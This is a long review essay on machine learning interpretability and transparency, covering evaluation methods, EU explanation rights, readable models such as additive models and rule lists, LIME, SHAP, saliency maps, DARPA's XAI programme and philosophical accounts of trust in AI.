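In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wanted researchers to judge interpretability by experiment instead of relying on "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people need explanations when a problem cannot be fully specified in formal terms. Nobody needs one from a machine that sorts letters by postcode, either because its mistakes matter little or because long use has shown that it works. They distinguished incomplete specification from uncertainty. An engineer who is unsure where a missile is can still calculate how large the error could be, but nobody can list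 every way in which a complex system might fail, or every kind of discrimination a lender should avoid.

They then proposed three ways to test an explanation:

| Test | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the explanation's help |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Given an explanation and an input, people predict the model's output |
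| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A researcher counts the nodes in a decision tree |

Tests without human participants are meaningful only if studies with participants support them. Counting the nodes in a decision tree, for example, is a reasonable measure if somebody has already shown that people understand smaller trees better and that this helps them in their work. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to establish those links, but few did, at least in work on language models. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that researchers rarely ran tests on real applications, because such tests take a long time and apply to only one use.

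When researchers tested explanations on people, the results could be mixed. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) describes two studies of a program that rated the emotion in a piece of writing, either as a whole or word by word. The word-by-word version showed more of how the program worked, and some users valued it for that. Others found it distracting, or thought the less transparent version had more sophisticated abilities. Some of those who saw more detail wrongly concluded that the program was making mistakes, so even an accurate explanation can leave people with a false belief about a system.

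### From transparency to accountability

Many people wanted transparency because they expected it to make companies and governments answer for their systems. That argument needs at least four premises:

1. The disclosure shows how the system really made its decisions.
2. The people who receive the disclosure can understand it.
3. People who find a fault can get the system changed.
4. The disclosure does less harm than good.

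Code often fails to show how a system made its decisions. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that the source code of a machine learning system shows how the system learns, but not the rule it learned from the data. If the system updates itself after every case, any published version is immediately out of date. A person can also doubt that an official applied the published rule to her. The paper's main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which allocates a limited number of visas at random. An official could rerun the draw until the people he favored won, and someone reading the code could not tell.

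Experts have trouble understanding systems too. Kroll and his colleagues mention the multibillion-dollar industry that looks for malicious software, which would hardly exist if reading a program were enough to know what it does. Testing helps, but no one can try every possible input. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford give the example of Google's photo app, which labelled Black people "gorillas". The engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say precisely where the fault was.

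Ananny and Crawford's larger objection is that disclosure often relies on shame, so it has power only over organisations that shame can hurt, and only if some institution is ready to use the information. They cite data brokers, which have so far withstood demands for openness. Broward County, where officials said they used COMPAS scores as before, also fits the objection well. *Gender Shades* is a partial counterexample, because the companies it named released better versions within about a year. Those companies had customers to lose and a fault they could fix, which a county court mostly lacks.

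The usual example of harm is gaming. If the tax authority publishes the signs of fraud it looks for, tax cheats will avoid them. Lipton describes a legal version in credit scoring, where a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. How serious this is depends on the rule. Kroll and his colleagues observe that people can game a feature that is easy to change more readily than one like annual income. A borrower who learns that income matters and finds a better-paid job has become a lower credit risk. But if the lender ZestFinance announced that it penalised applicants for writing in capital letters, applicants would stop doing so without becoming any more likely to repay. The gaming objection is strongest for rules based on such quirks, which are also the rules applicants have most reason to question.

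Accurate information can do harm even when nobody cheats. Weller borrows an example from traffic theory in which six cars split evenly between two routes, each taking 83 units of time. When the drivers learn of a road linking the routes, each chooses the fastest path for themselves, the shared stretches fill up, and every trip takes 92. He also warns against treating transparency as a goal in itself. If a driverless car passed demanding safety tests and almost never crashed, he thinks it might make sense to use it without fully understanding it.

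Kroll and his colleagues wanted to check some properties of a system directly, without publishing the code. They cared most about procedural regularity, which means that an agency applied the same rule to everyone and set the rule before it knew whose cases would come up. Their method uses two cryptographic tools.

First, the agency publishes a commitment, a string of digits computed from its rule. The string reveals nothing about the rule, but if the agency later substitutes a different one, the mismatch will show. With each decision, the agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that the committed rule, applied to that person's data, gives the announced result. The proof discloses neither the rule nor the data. For a lottery, the random numbers have to come from a source that no interested party controls. Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability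 in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes how to combine these pieces into a log that anyone can check and that preserves evidence for a later investigation.

Such proofs deal well with doubts about whether an agency followed its own rule. They do not show that the rule is good, as Kroll and his colleagues acknowledge. An agency could also prove that its rule ignores race, but that is only fairness through unawareness. Somebody still has to judge the rule, so a court or regulator may need to see the rule itself. Extending the proofs to machine learning was also hard at first. An early system described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and its developers still wanted to make the cryptography more efficient.

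### The right to an explanation in EU law

European lawyers argued over whether people already had a right to one kind of transparency, an explanation of a particular decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions made by a computer alone that significantly affect someone. When such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which says the person should be able to obtain an explanation of "the decision reached".

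In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman predicted that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would "effectively create" a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They argued that the recital that mentions an explanation guides how the law is read but is not binding, and that the safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include one. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019) summarises other limits they saw, including that a person must show significant consequences and can ask for an explanation only after the decision.

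Wachter and Mittelstadt still wanted people to get reasons. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they and Chris Russell proposed that companies tell people what would have changed the outcome. For instance, a lender could tell an applicant that they would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income. A company can do this without revealing how its model works. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale doubted that explanations were the right remedy and asked whether people needed a right to better decisions instead.

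In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, answered the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the judgment. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had scored her, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

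The judges held that Article 15, read together with recital 71, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. An expert in the Austrian case had said that CK needed the mathematical formula, among other things. The judges disagreed, because neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. They suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Goodman and Flaxman were therefore correct that the right exists, but the explanation the judges had in mind closely resembles the one Wachter and her co-authors proposed.

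According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to hand the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A credit agency cannot easily avoid its obligations by saying that its client made the decision. A note by the law firm Arthur Cox, *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, cites a 2023 ruling that a score counts as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it.

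Ananny and Crawford's point about power also applies to legal rights, since a person can have a right to an explanation and still not get one. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the order, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. More than five years later, CK was still in court over the explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, adds a second right. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or score credit. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover cases where a manager approved a program's recommendation. It applies only where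 other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR will probably remain the more important law for fully automated refusals of credit.

### Datasheets and model cards

A right to an explanation helps one person after a decision, while two proposals from 2018 aimed to inform people before they used a system. One of them, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and her colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with a document like the ones electronics makers supply with components. The document would record why and how the data was collected, whom it covers and which uses to avoid.

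In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed a short document to accompany a trained model. A model card lists the model's intended uses and reports test results separately for different groups and combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women. If Microsoft and IBM had published such cards in 2017, their customers could have read the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru had to measure. But a model card depends on the developer's honesty, because a company can leave out the group its model serves worst.

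Large AI developers now often publish documents of this kind with their models, some called "system cards". The evidence that they help people outside the field is weak. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports that technical people largely write transparency documents for other technical people, and that the documents fall short of what others need for legal and practical purposes. It also notes that few studies of generative AI have compared what developers, users and policymakers need.

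Developers still disagree about the purpose of transparency. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) interviewed early builders of systems in which several language models work together. One wanted transparency to tell users what the tool can and cannot do, so that they would not rely on it too much. Others wanted it mainly for themselves, to see what each model was working on and what information it had.

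## Methods for explaining and simplifying models

Researchers in the mid-2010s worked on readable models and on post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to explain a model's outputs. They often cited a pneumonia study from the 1990s as an example.

### Additive models and the asthma rule

The study compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate program learned if-then rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers showed this rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern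 in the data. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to treat them as outpatients would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same records. The researchers knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without asthma patients. What worried them was everything else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got prompt care, a network could treat pregnancy as protective, and nobody would find out by looking at its weights. So the project chose logistic regression, a simpler model, although on one dataset its AUC was 0.77 against 0.86 for the neural network. (The AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model gives a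 higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

Caruana and his colleagues went back to the problem with a generalized additive model, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to another scale (usually the logarithm of the odds), and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one fact, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the patient's score. An additive model lets these curves bend, whereas logistic regression requires straight lines. The last sum covers pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, and a doctor can view each pair's effect as a heat map. The program fits the single curves first, then searches for pairs that account for the remaining errors, and keeps only as many as improve predictions on data it did not train on.

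The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs. Its age curve rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for patients 85 and over. If the scale is log odds, this 0.6 difference multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8, other things being equal. On 4,352 test patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model roughly matched them.

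The readable model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but now anyone could see the term and set it to zero or redraw it. The model had similar terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and his colleagues suspected that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Finding these two terms is better evidence for readable models than finding the asthma term, because the asthma effect was already known.

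Whether such a term is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana said in a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer but needed repair before doctors used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, and asthma patients do survive more often under it. The curve shows only that asthma lowers the score, and doctors had to explain why.

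### Rule lists

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that the CORELS program learned from ProPublica's Broward County data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about a defendant.

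The list is still subject to the conflict between fairness criteria, but a defendant can see that it treats young men differently from young women of the same age and can object to that in court.

CORELS finds the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 training cases, an extra rule has to correct at least 100 mistakes to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one. Older programs added whichever condition looked best at each step and pruned afterwards, and they could end up with 200 conditions where five would have done as well. CORELS uses theorems to discard whole families of lists that cannot contain the best one. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

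### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, left the model as it was and explained its predictions one at a time. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), relies on the fact that a complicated curve often looks nearly straight from close up. It needs no access to the inside of the model. To explain why a classifier labelled a document or a photograph as it did, LIME

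1. divides the input into parts that mean something to a person, such as words, or patches of similar pixels;
2. makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out;
3. runs the model on every copy and records its output;
4. gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original;
5. fits a linear model with only a few parts, often ten or fewer, to the weighted results.

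The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A large positive one means that the part pushed the model towards its answer. In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

G is the set of candidate simple models, f is the model to be explained, z is an altered copy of the original x, and z′ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy kept. L measures how badly the simple model g imitates f on the copies. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and in the experiments it only barred g from using more than a fixed number of parts.

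To check LIME against known answers, Ribeiro and his colleagues first trained models that used at most ten words for any prediction. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They then tried a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on ordinary web pages about religion. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), and most crowd workers who saw explanations of both picked it as the better one.

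In their best-known experiment, they trained a bad classifier on purpose. They gave it 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. Then 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Afterwards the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches of each image that had influenced the prediction.

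| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and a second look alone might have helped some students. The flaw was also easier to recognise than the problem with the asthma rule, which doctors had to explain, because everyone knows that snow in the background does not make a dog a wolf.

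LIME has limits that follow from its design. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches cannot reveal the reason, because no particular patch is responsible. If the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even near the original input, no linear approximation will describe it well. Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs can also give different explanations. Ribeiro and his colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that the uncertainty in its explanations was too important to overlook.

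### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee tried to derive LIME's weights and penalty, which its inventors had chosen by judgement. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from its features. Their method, SHAP, divides up that sum using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

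Let F be the set of all features, and let f(S) be the model's prediction when it knows only the features in S. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when the model is given feature i after those features. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes to the prediction across all possible orders.

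Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from two features, her low income and her high debt. There are only two possible orders for these features.

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Income only | 30% |
| Debt only | 24% |
| Both | 50% |

Income adds 10 points if it is added first and 26 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 18. Debt adds 4 points if first and 20 if second, so its SHAP value is 12. The two values sum to 30 points, the difference between 20% and 50%.

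Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the contributions add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature contributes zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same regardless of the other features, the contribution assigned to that feature does not fall. LIME with its original settings can violate the first or third property.

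The theorem guarantees a consistent division, which may not be what the applicant needs. On their own, her income and debt account for only 14 of the 30 points. The other 16 come from the combination, and SHAP splits them evenly between the two without showing that it has done so. She might conclude that bringing her debt down to a typical level would lower her risk by 12 points, when it would lower it by about 20. The EU's Court of Justice suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result, and a SHAP value does not show this.

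Computing Shapley values exactly is also impractical, because the 46 features of the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the result approaches the Shapley values. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so Kernel SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases, which amounts to assuming that the features are independent. It may therefore run the model on a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history and use the output to explain a real person's score.

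### Saliency maps for images

LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network. Researchers who had access to the network's weights could use a faster method, the saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance. The simplest version uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for "bird" on image x, then

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is just the pair of weights (w₁, w₂).

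Gradient maps of real networks look speckled, so researchers devised variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives crisp outlines. GradCAM produces a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided GradCAM combines that map with guided backpropagation to add detail.

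People had often judged saliency methods by how sensible their maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, until no trained weights remained. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely. Gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

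In a second test, Adebayo and his colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model and produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. A doctor who used such a method to check a scanner's software could get a convincing outline of a tumour from a network that had not learned to detect tumours.

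After the researchers scrambled several layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of the bird, but the signs of its values, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against "bird", no longer matched those in the original map. A person looking at the picture would probably miss the change in signs.

The tests can rule a method out, but passing them proves only that the map depends on the network somehow. Rudin shows an image whose map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". The maps show where the network looked but not why it would choose one label over the other. Researchers still use the tests on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first test to an image model built to be interpretable, and the model's maps changed a great deal when its weights did.

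### Explanations that hide bias

These methods assume that the developer is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company could build a classifier that decides by race alone but looks harmless under both methods. Adebayo and colleagues cite similar attacks on saliency maps.

These results matter most for audits. A developer who uses LIME to find faults in her own model has no reason to deceive herself, but a lender under investigation has a reason to deceive the regulator, who may see only the explanations and the outputs. Misleading explanations are less likely to hide discrimination from an audit of real decisions, such as ProPublica's, because the discrimination still shows up in how people are treated.

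### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concluded that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of her arguments is that a perfectly accurate explanation would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person denied a loan cannot know whether her case is among the other 10%.

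Even an explanation that reproduces all of a model's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. In the Broward County data, race correlates with age and criminal record. A second model could therefore use race to imitate a risk score that uses only age and prior arrests, and wrongly explain a high score by saying that the defendant is Black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own model, with race as an input, to the COMPAS scores. Her criticism applies to claims about how COMPAS computes its scores, but not to the gap in false positive rates, which is calculated from outcomes.

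Rudin also had practical objections to COMPAS. Clerks enter its 130-odd facts by hand, and if 1% are wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake that could change someone's bail. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves, and she suspected that many judges did not know this. Both problems would be easy to spot with a three-rule list.

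Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. This supposed trade-off is the usual defence of opaque models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it let her team find and correct errors in the data. Caruana's pneumonia results and the CORELS list fit this pattern.

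Companies have a commercial reason to resist readable models, since nobody will pay per prediction for three short rules they could apply themselves. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that the model would be readable if its owner published it. She therefore proposed that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require vendors to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

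Rudin's opponents can point to tasks where no such model exists. Lundberg and Lee observed that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin grants that deep learning greatly improved image recognition, but she believes developers can make those networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy. She also allows that some high-stakes decisions might require a complete black box, though she had not come across one in her work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance. Large language models have since widened the gap between what complex and interpretable models can do. They can summarise a medical record, for example, which no existing rule list can do.

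Readable models also become harder to understand as they grow. Caruana and his colleagues applied their additive model to hospital readmissions, using thousands of facts about each patient, and it predicted as well as the best opaque method. A doctor can inspect any one of its curves but could not work through the whole model in her head, so it fails Lipton's test of simulatability. Building a readable model also takes more skill and labour, and many organisations have no one who can do it.

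Rudin's argument seems to be the stronger one for credit scores and bail, where the data are tabular and the accuracy gap is small or absent. Her milder proposal would help with the doubtful cases, because vendors would have to show how much accuracy they gain from secrecy or complexity.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The largest organised effort of the period was a four-year programme on explainable AI (XAI), launched in May 2017 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its goal as letting users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. The intended users included intelligence analysts, who have to decide which recommendations to pursue from software that searches huge amounts of data, and operators, who send autonomous vehicles on missions and need to know when the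 vehicles will fail.

DARPA funded eleven teams to build systems using three approaches. Some teams altered deep networks to learn more explainable features or generate explanations, and some worked on models with a readable structure. Others, like LIME, probed an opaque model from outside and inferred a simpler one. A twelfth team, made up of psychologists, studied what makes an explanation satisfying and useful.

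DARPA justified the programme with a graph on which accuracy falls as explainability rises, from deep learning at one end to decision trees at the other. Rudin objected that the graph had no data and no units on its axes. Gunning and Aha called it "notional" but still believed that the trade-off was real.

DARPA's testing plan was better than most in the field. DARPA held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation works, and Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for such experiments. Teams were to compare users who got full explanations, partial ones or none, along with users of a standard system that could not explain itself. They would measure users' satisfaction, how well users could predict the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

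About 12,700 people had taken part by July 2021, when DARPA's Matt Turek reviewed the results in a briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. Turek listed these as general conclusions and didn't say how large the effects were, but they suggest that users liking explanations is poor evidence that the explanations help them.

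In one study, radiologists looked at a program that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays and explains its answers with similar examples from its training data. They could predict the program's answer better than they could predict the condition. This is a success by one of DARPA's measures because they understood the program, but it does not show that they would diagnose patients better with it. Some explanations helped developers instead. One team used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was using the right evidence, and raised its accuracy on similar-looking birds from 82.3% to 85.0%.

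Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, reported that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and that these are often hard to break. It also found that many agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain. Even an accurate explanation of what such an agent just did may do little to help the operator predict what it will do next.

LIME, a post-hoc explanation method, appeared more than a year before the start of DARPA's programme, which added money and a name. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) nevertheless dates the rise of post-hoc explanation to that programme. It also describes LIME and SHAP as both popular and fragile.

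### Post-hoc explanation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now commonly distinguish between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a person, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. Early work tended to mix the two. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in law an unfaithful explanation can make biased or arbitrary decisions look principled. A common test of faithfulness is to hide the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the predicted probability drops. Another is to keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same.

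LIME and SHAP usually beat chance on such tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared five methods on a small language model and found that LIME and two versions of SHAP did better than both a random ranking and a method that removes one word at a time. But the scores depended on how the researchers hid a word. On one task, replacing the word with a placeholder lowered Kernel SHAP's score from 0.658 to 0.584, although the model and the explanation method stayed the same.

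How well these methods work depends even more on the data, so good results on one problem are little assurance about another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how well each method's ranking of features matched the features' real effects on the model, on a scale where a random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality.

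SHAP did worse when researchers applied it to the internal features of a language model, which are studied in mechanistic interpretability. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features with the effects of altering them. The values correlated weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and did not reliably predict its direction, so someone using them to change an outcome could move it the wrong way.

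Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the word "faithful". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that each test checks a different claim about the model, so an explanation can pass one and fail another without either test being faulty. Its main case is a US bank's proposed procedure for explaining credit refusals, which ranks the reasons by a version of the Shapley value and lists a fixed number of them. Whether the list is faithful depends on what the applicant takes it to mean. It may accurately describe what set her apart from other applicants but be a poor guide to what she should change, as in the example of income and debt.

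*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of engineering will close the gap between a model and an explanation based only on its inputs and outputs. The gap can be small for simple models, where LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words, but an outside auditor cannot assume it is small when a model's owner has something to hide. The paper recommends using readable models or inspecting the weights directly, and otherwise accepting that a clean post-hoc audit does not certify a model as fair. Companies rarely grant the access needed to inspect the weights.

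## What trustworthiness meant

A misleading explanation can lead people to trust a system that does not deserve it. Trust is an attitude people can take towards almost anyone or anything, whereas trustworthiness is the property of the trusted person or thing that would justify that attitude. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients probably trusted her, because they had no way of knowing she was unqualified.

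### Misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thought that public debate paid too much attention to trust and too little to trustworthiness. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture from around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, she gave examples of misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust. Investors, including supposedly canny professionals, gave billions to Bernard Madoff, who was running a fraud. Some parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles.

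People can trust software too much or too little. Some students in the LIME experiment at first trusted the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. A pathologist would make the opposite mistake if she rejected the cancer-detection program from the 2016 contest because it made more errors than she did. She would do better to use it, because a pathologist and the program together made far fewer errors than a pathologist alone.

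O'Neill concluded that more trust is the wrong goal, since trust benefits the people who give it only if they place it well. Opinion polls are little help in deciding whom to trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but a patient can't tell from either figure whether to trust a particular doctor. The patient needs evidence of that doctor's honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. This evidence can be hard to get because people who are untrustworthy have to hide it.

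She also noticed that public trust had generally fallen during the decades in which institutions had to publish increasing numbers of reports and accounts. She thought one reason was that non-experts could not use most of this information. The same problem limits what a company achieves by publishing its source code.

### Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers think trust requires more than relying on someone. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that it also depends on the other person's goodwill, which is why trust can be betrayed. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) borrows an example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him as long as the sanctions last, but they have no reason to trust him.

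Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but not trust it. A computer that fails to start disappoints its owner but does not betray her, because it has no feelings towards her and nobody can hold it morally responsible. He was replying to a European Commission expert group, which had proposed in 2019 that the technology itself, as well as the people behind it, should be trustworthy. He feared that this language would shift responsibility away from those people. If a fault in a driverless car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer should answer for it, however independently the car made its decisions.

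*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes one reply, which is that people rely on the technology but trust its supplier. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, go further and argue that the machine itself can be trustworthy. They consider goodwill too human a requirement, since people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without supposing that it wishes them well. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its function. A cancer-detection program that misses the most common tumours is untrustworthy, even if it works exactly as its designers planned.

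This account handles bad design well but has trouble with systems whose function is to exploit people. A lender could build a program to find the borrowers most likely to accept terrible terms. Those borrowers would be foolish to trust the program even if it performed its function perfectly.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in a model as trust that it will uphold a particular "contract", a property it should maintain, such as equal accuracy for men and women. The trust is warranted if it results from the model's actual ability to maintain that property. Someone could therefore have good reason to trust a model's accuracy but not its fairness.

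For engineers, much of this dispute is about words, since both sides want systems that do what they should. But both views require more than reliability. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that was supposed to identify criminals from their facial features with high accuracy. Even if it were that accurate, a judge who jailed someone because of their facial features would violate that person's right to due process.

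### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

Computer engineers had been calling systems trustworthy for years, mostly without considering goodwill. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) traces research on such systems to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US National Academies. The National Science Foundation began funding a series of programmes on the subject in 2001.

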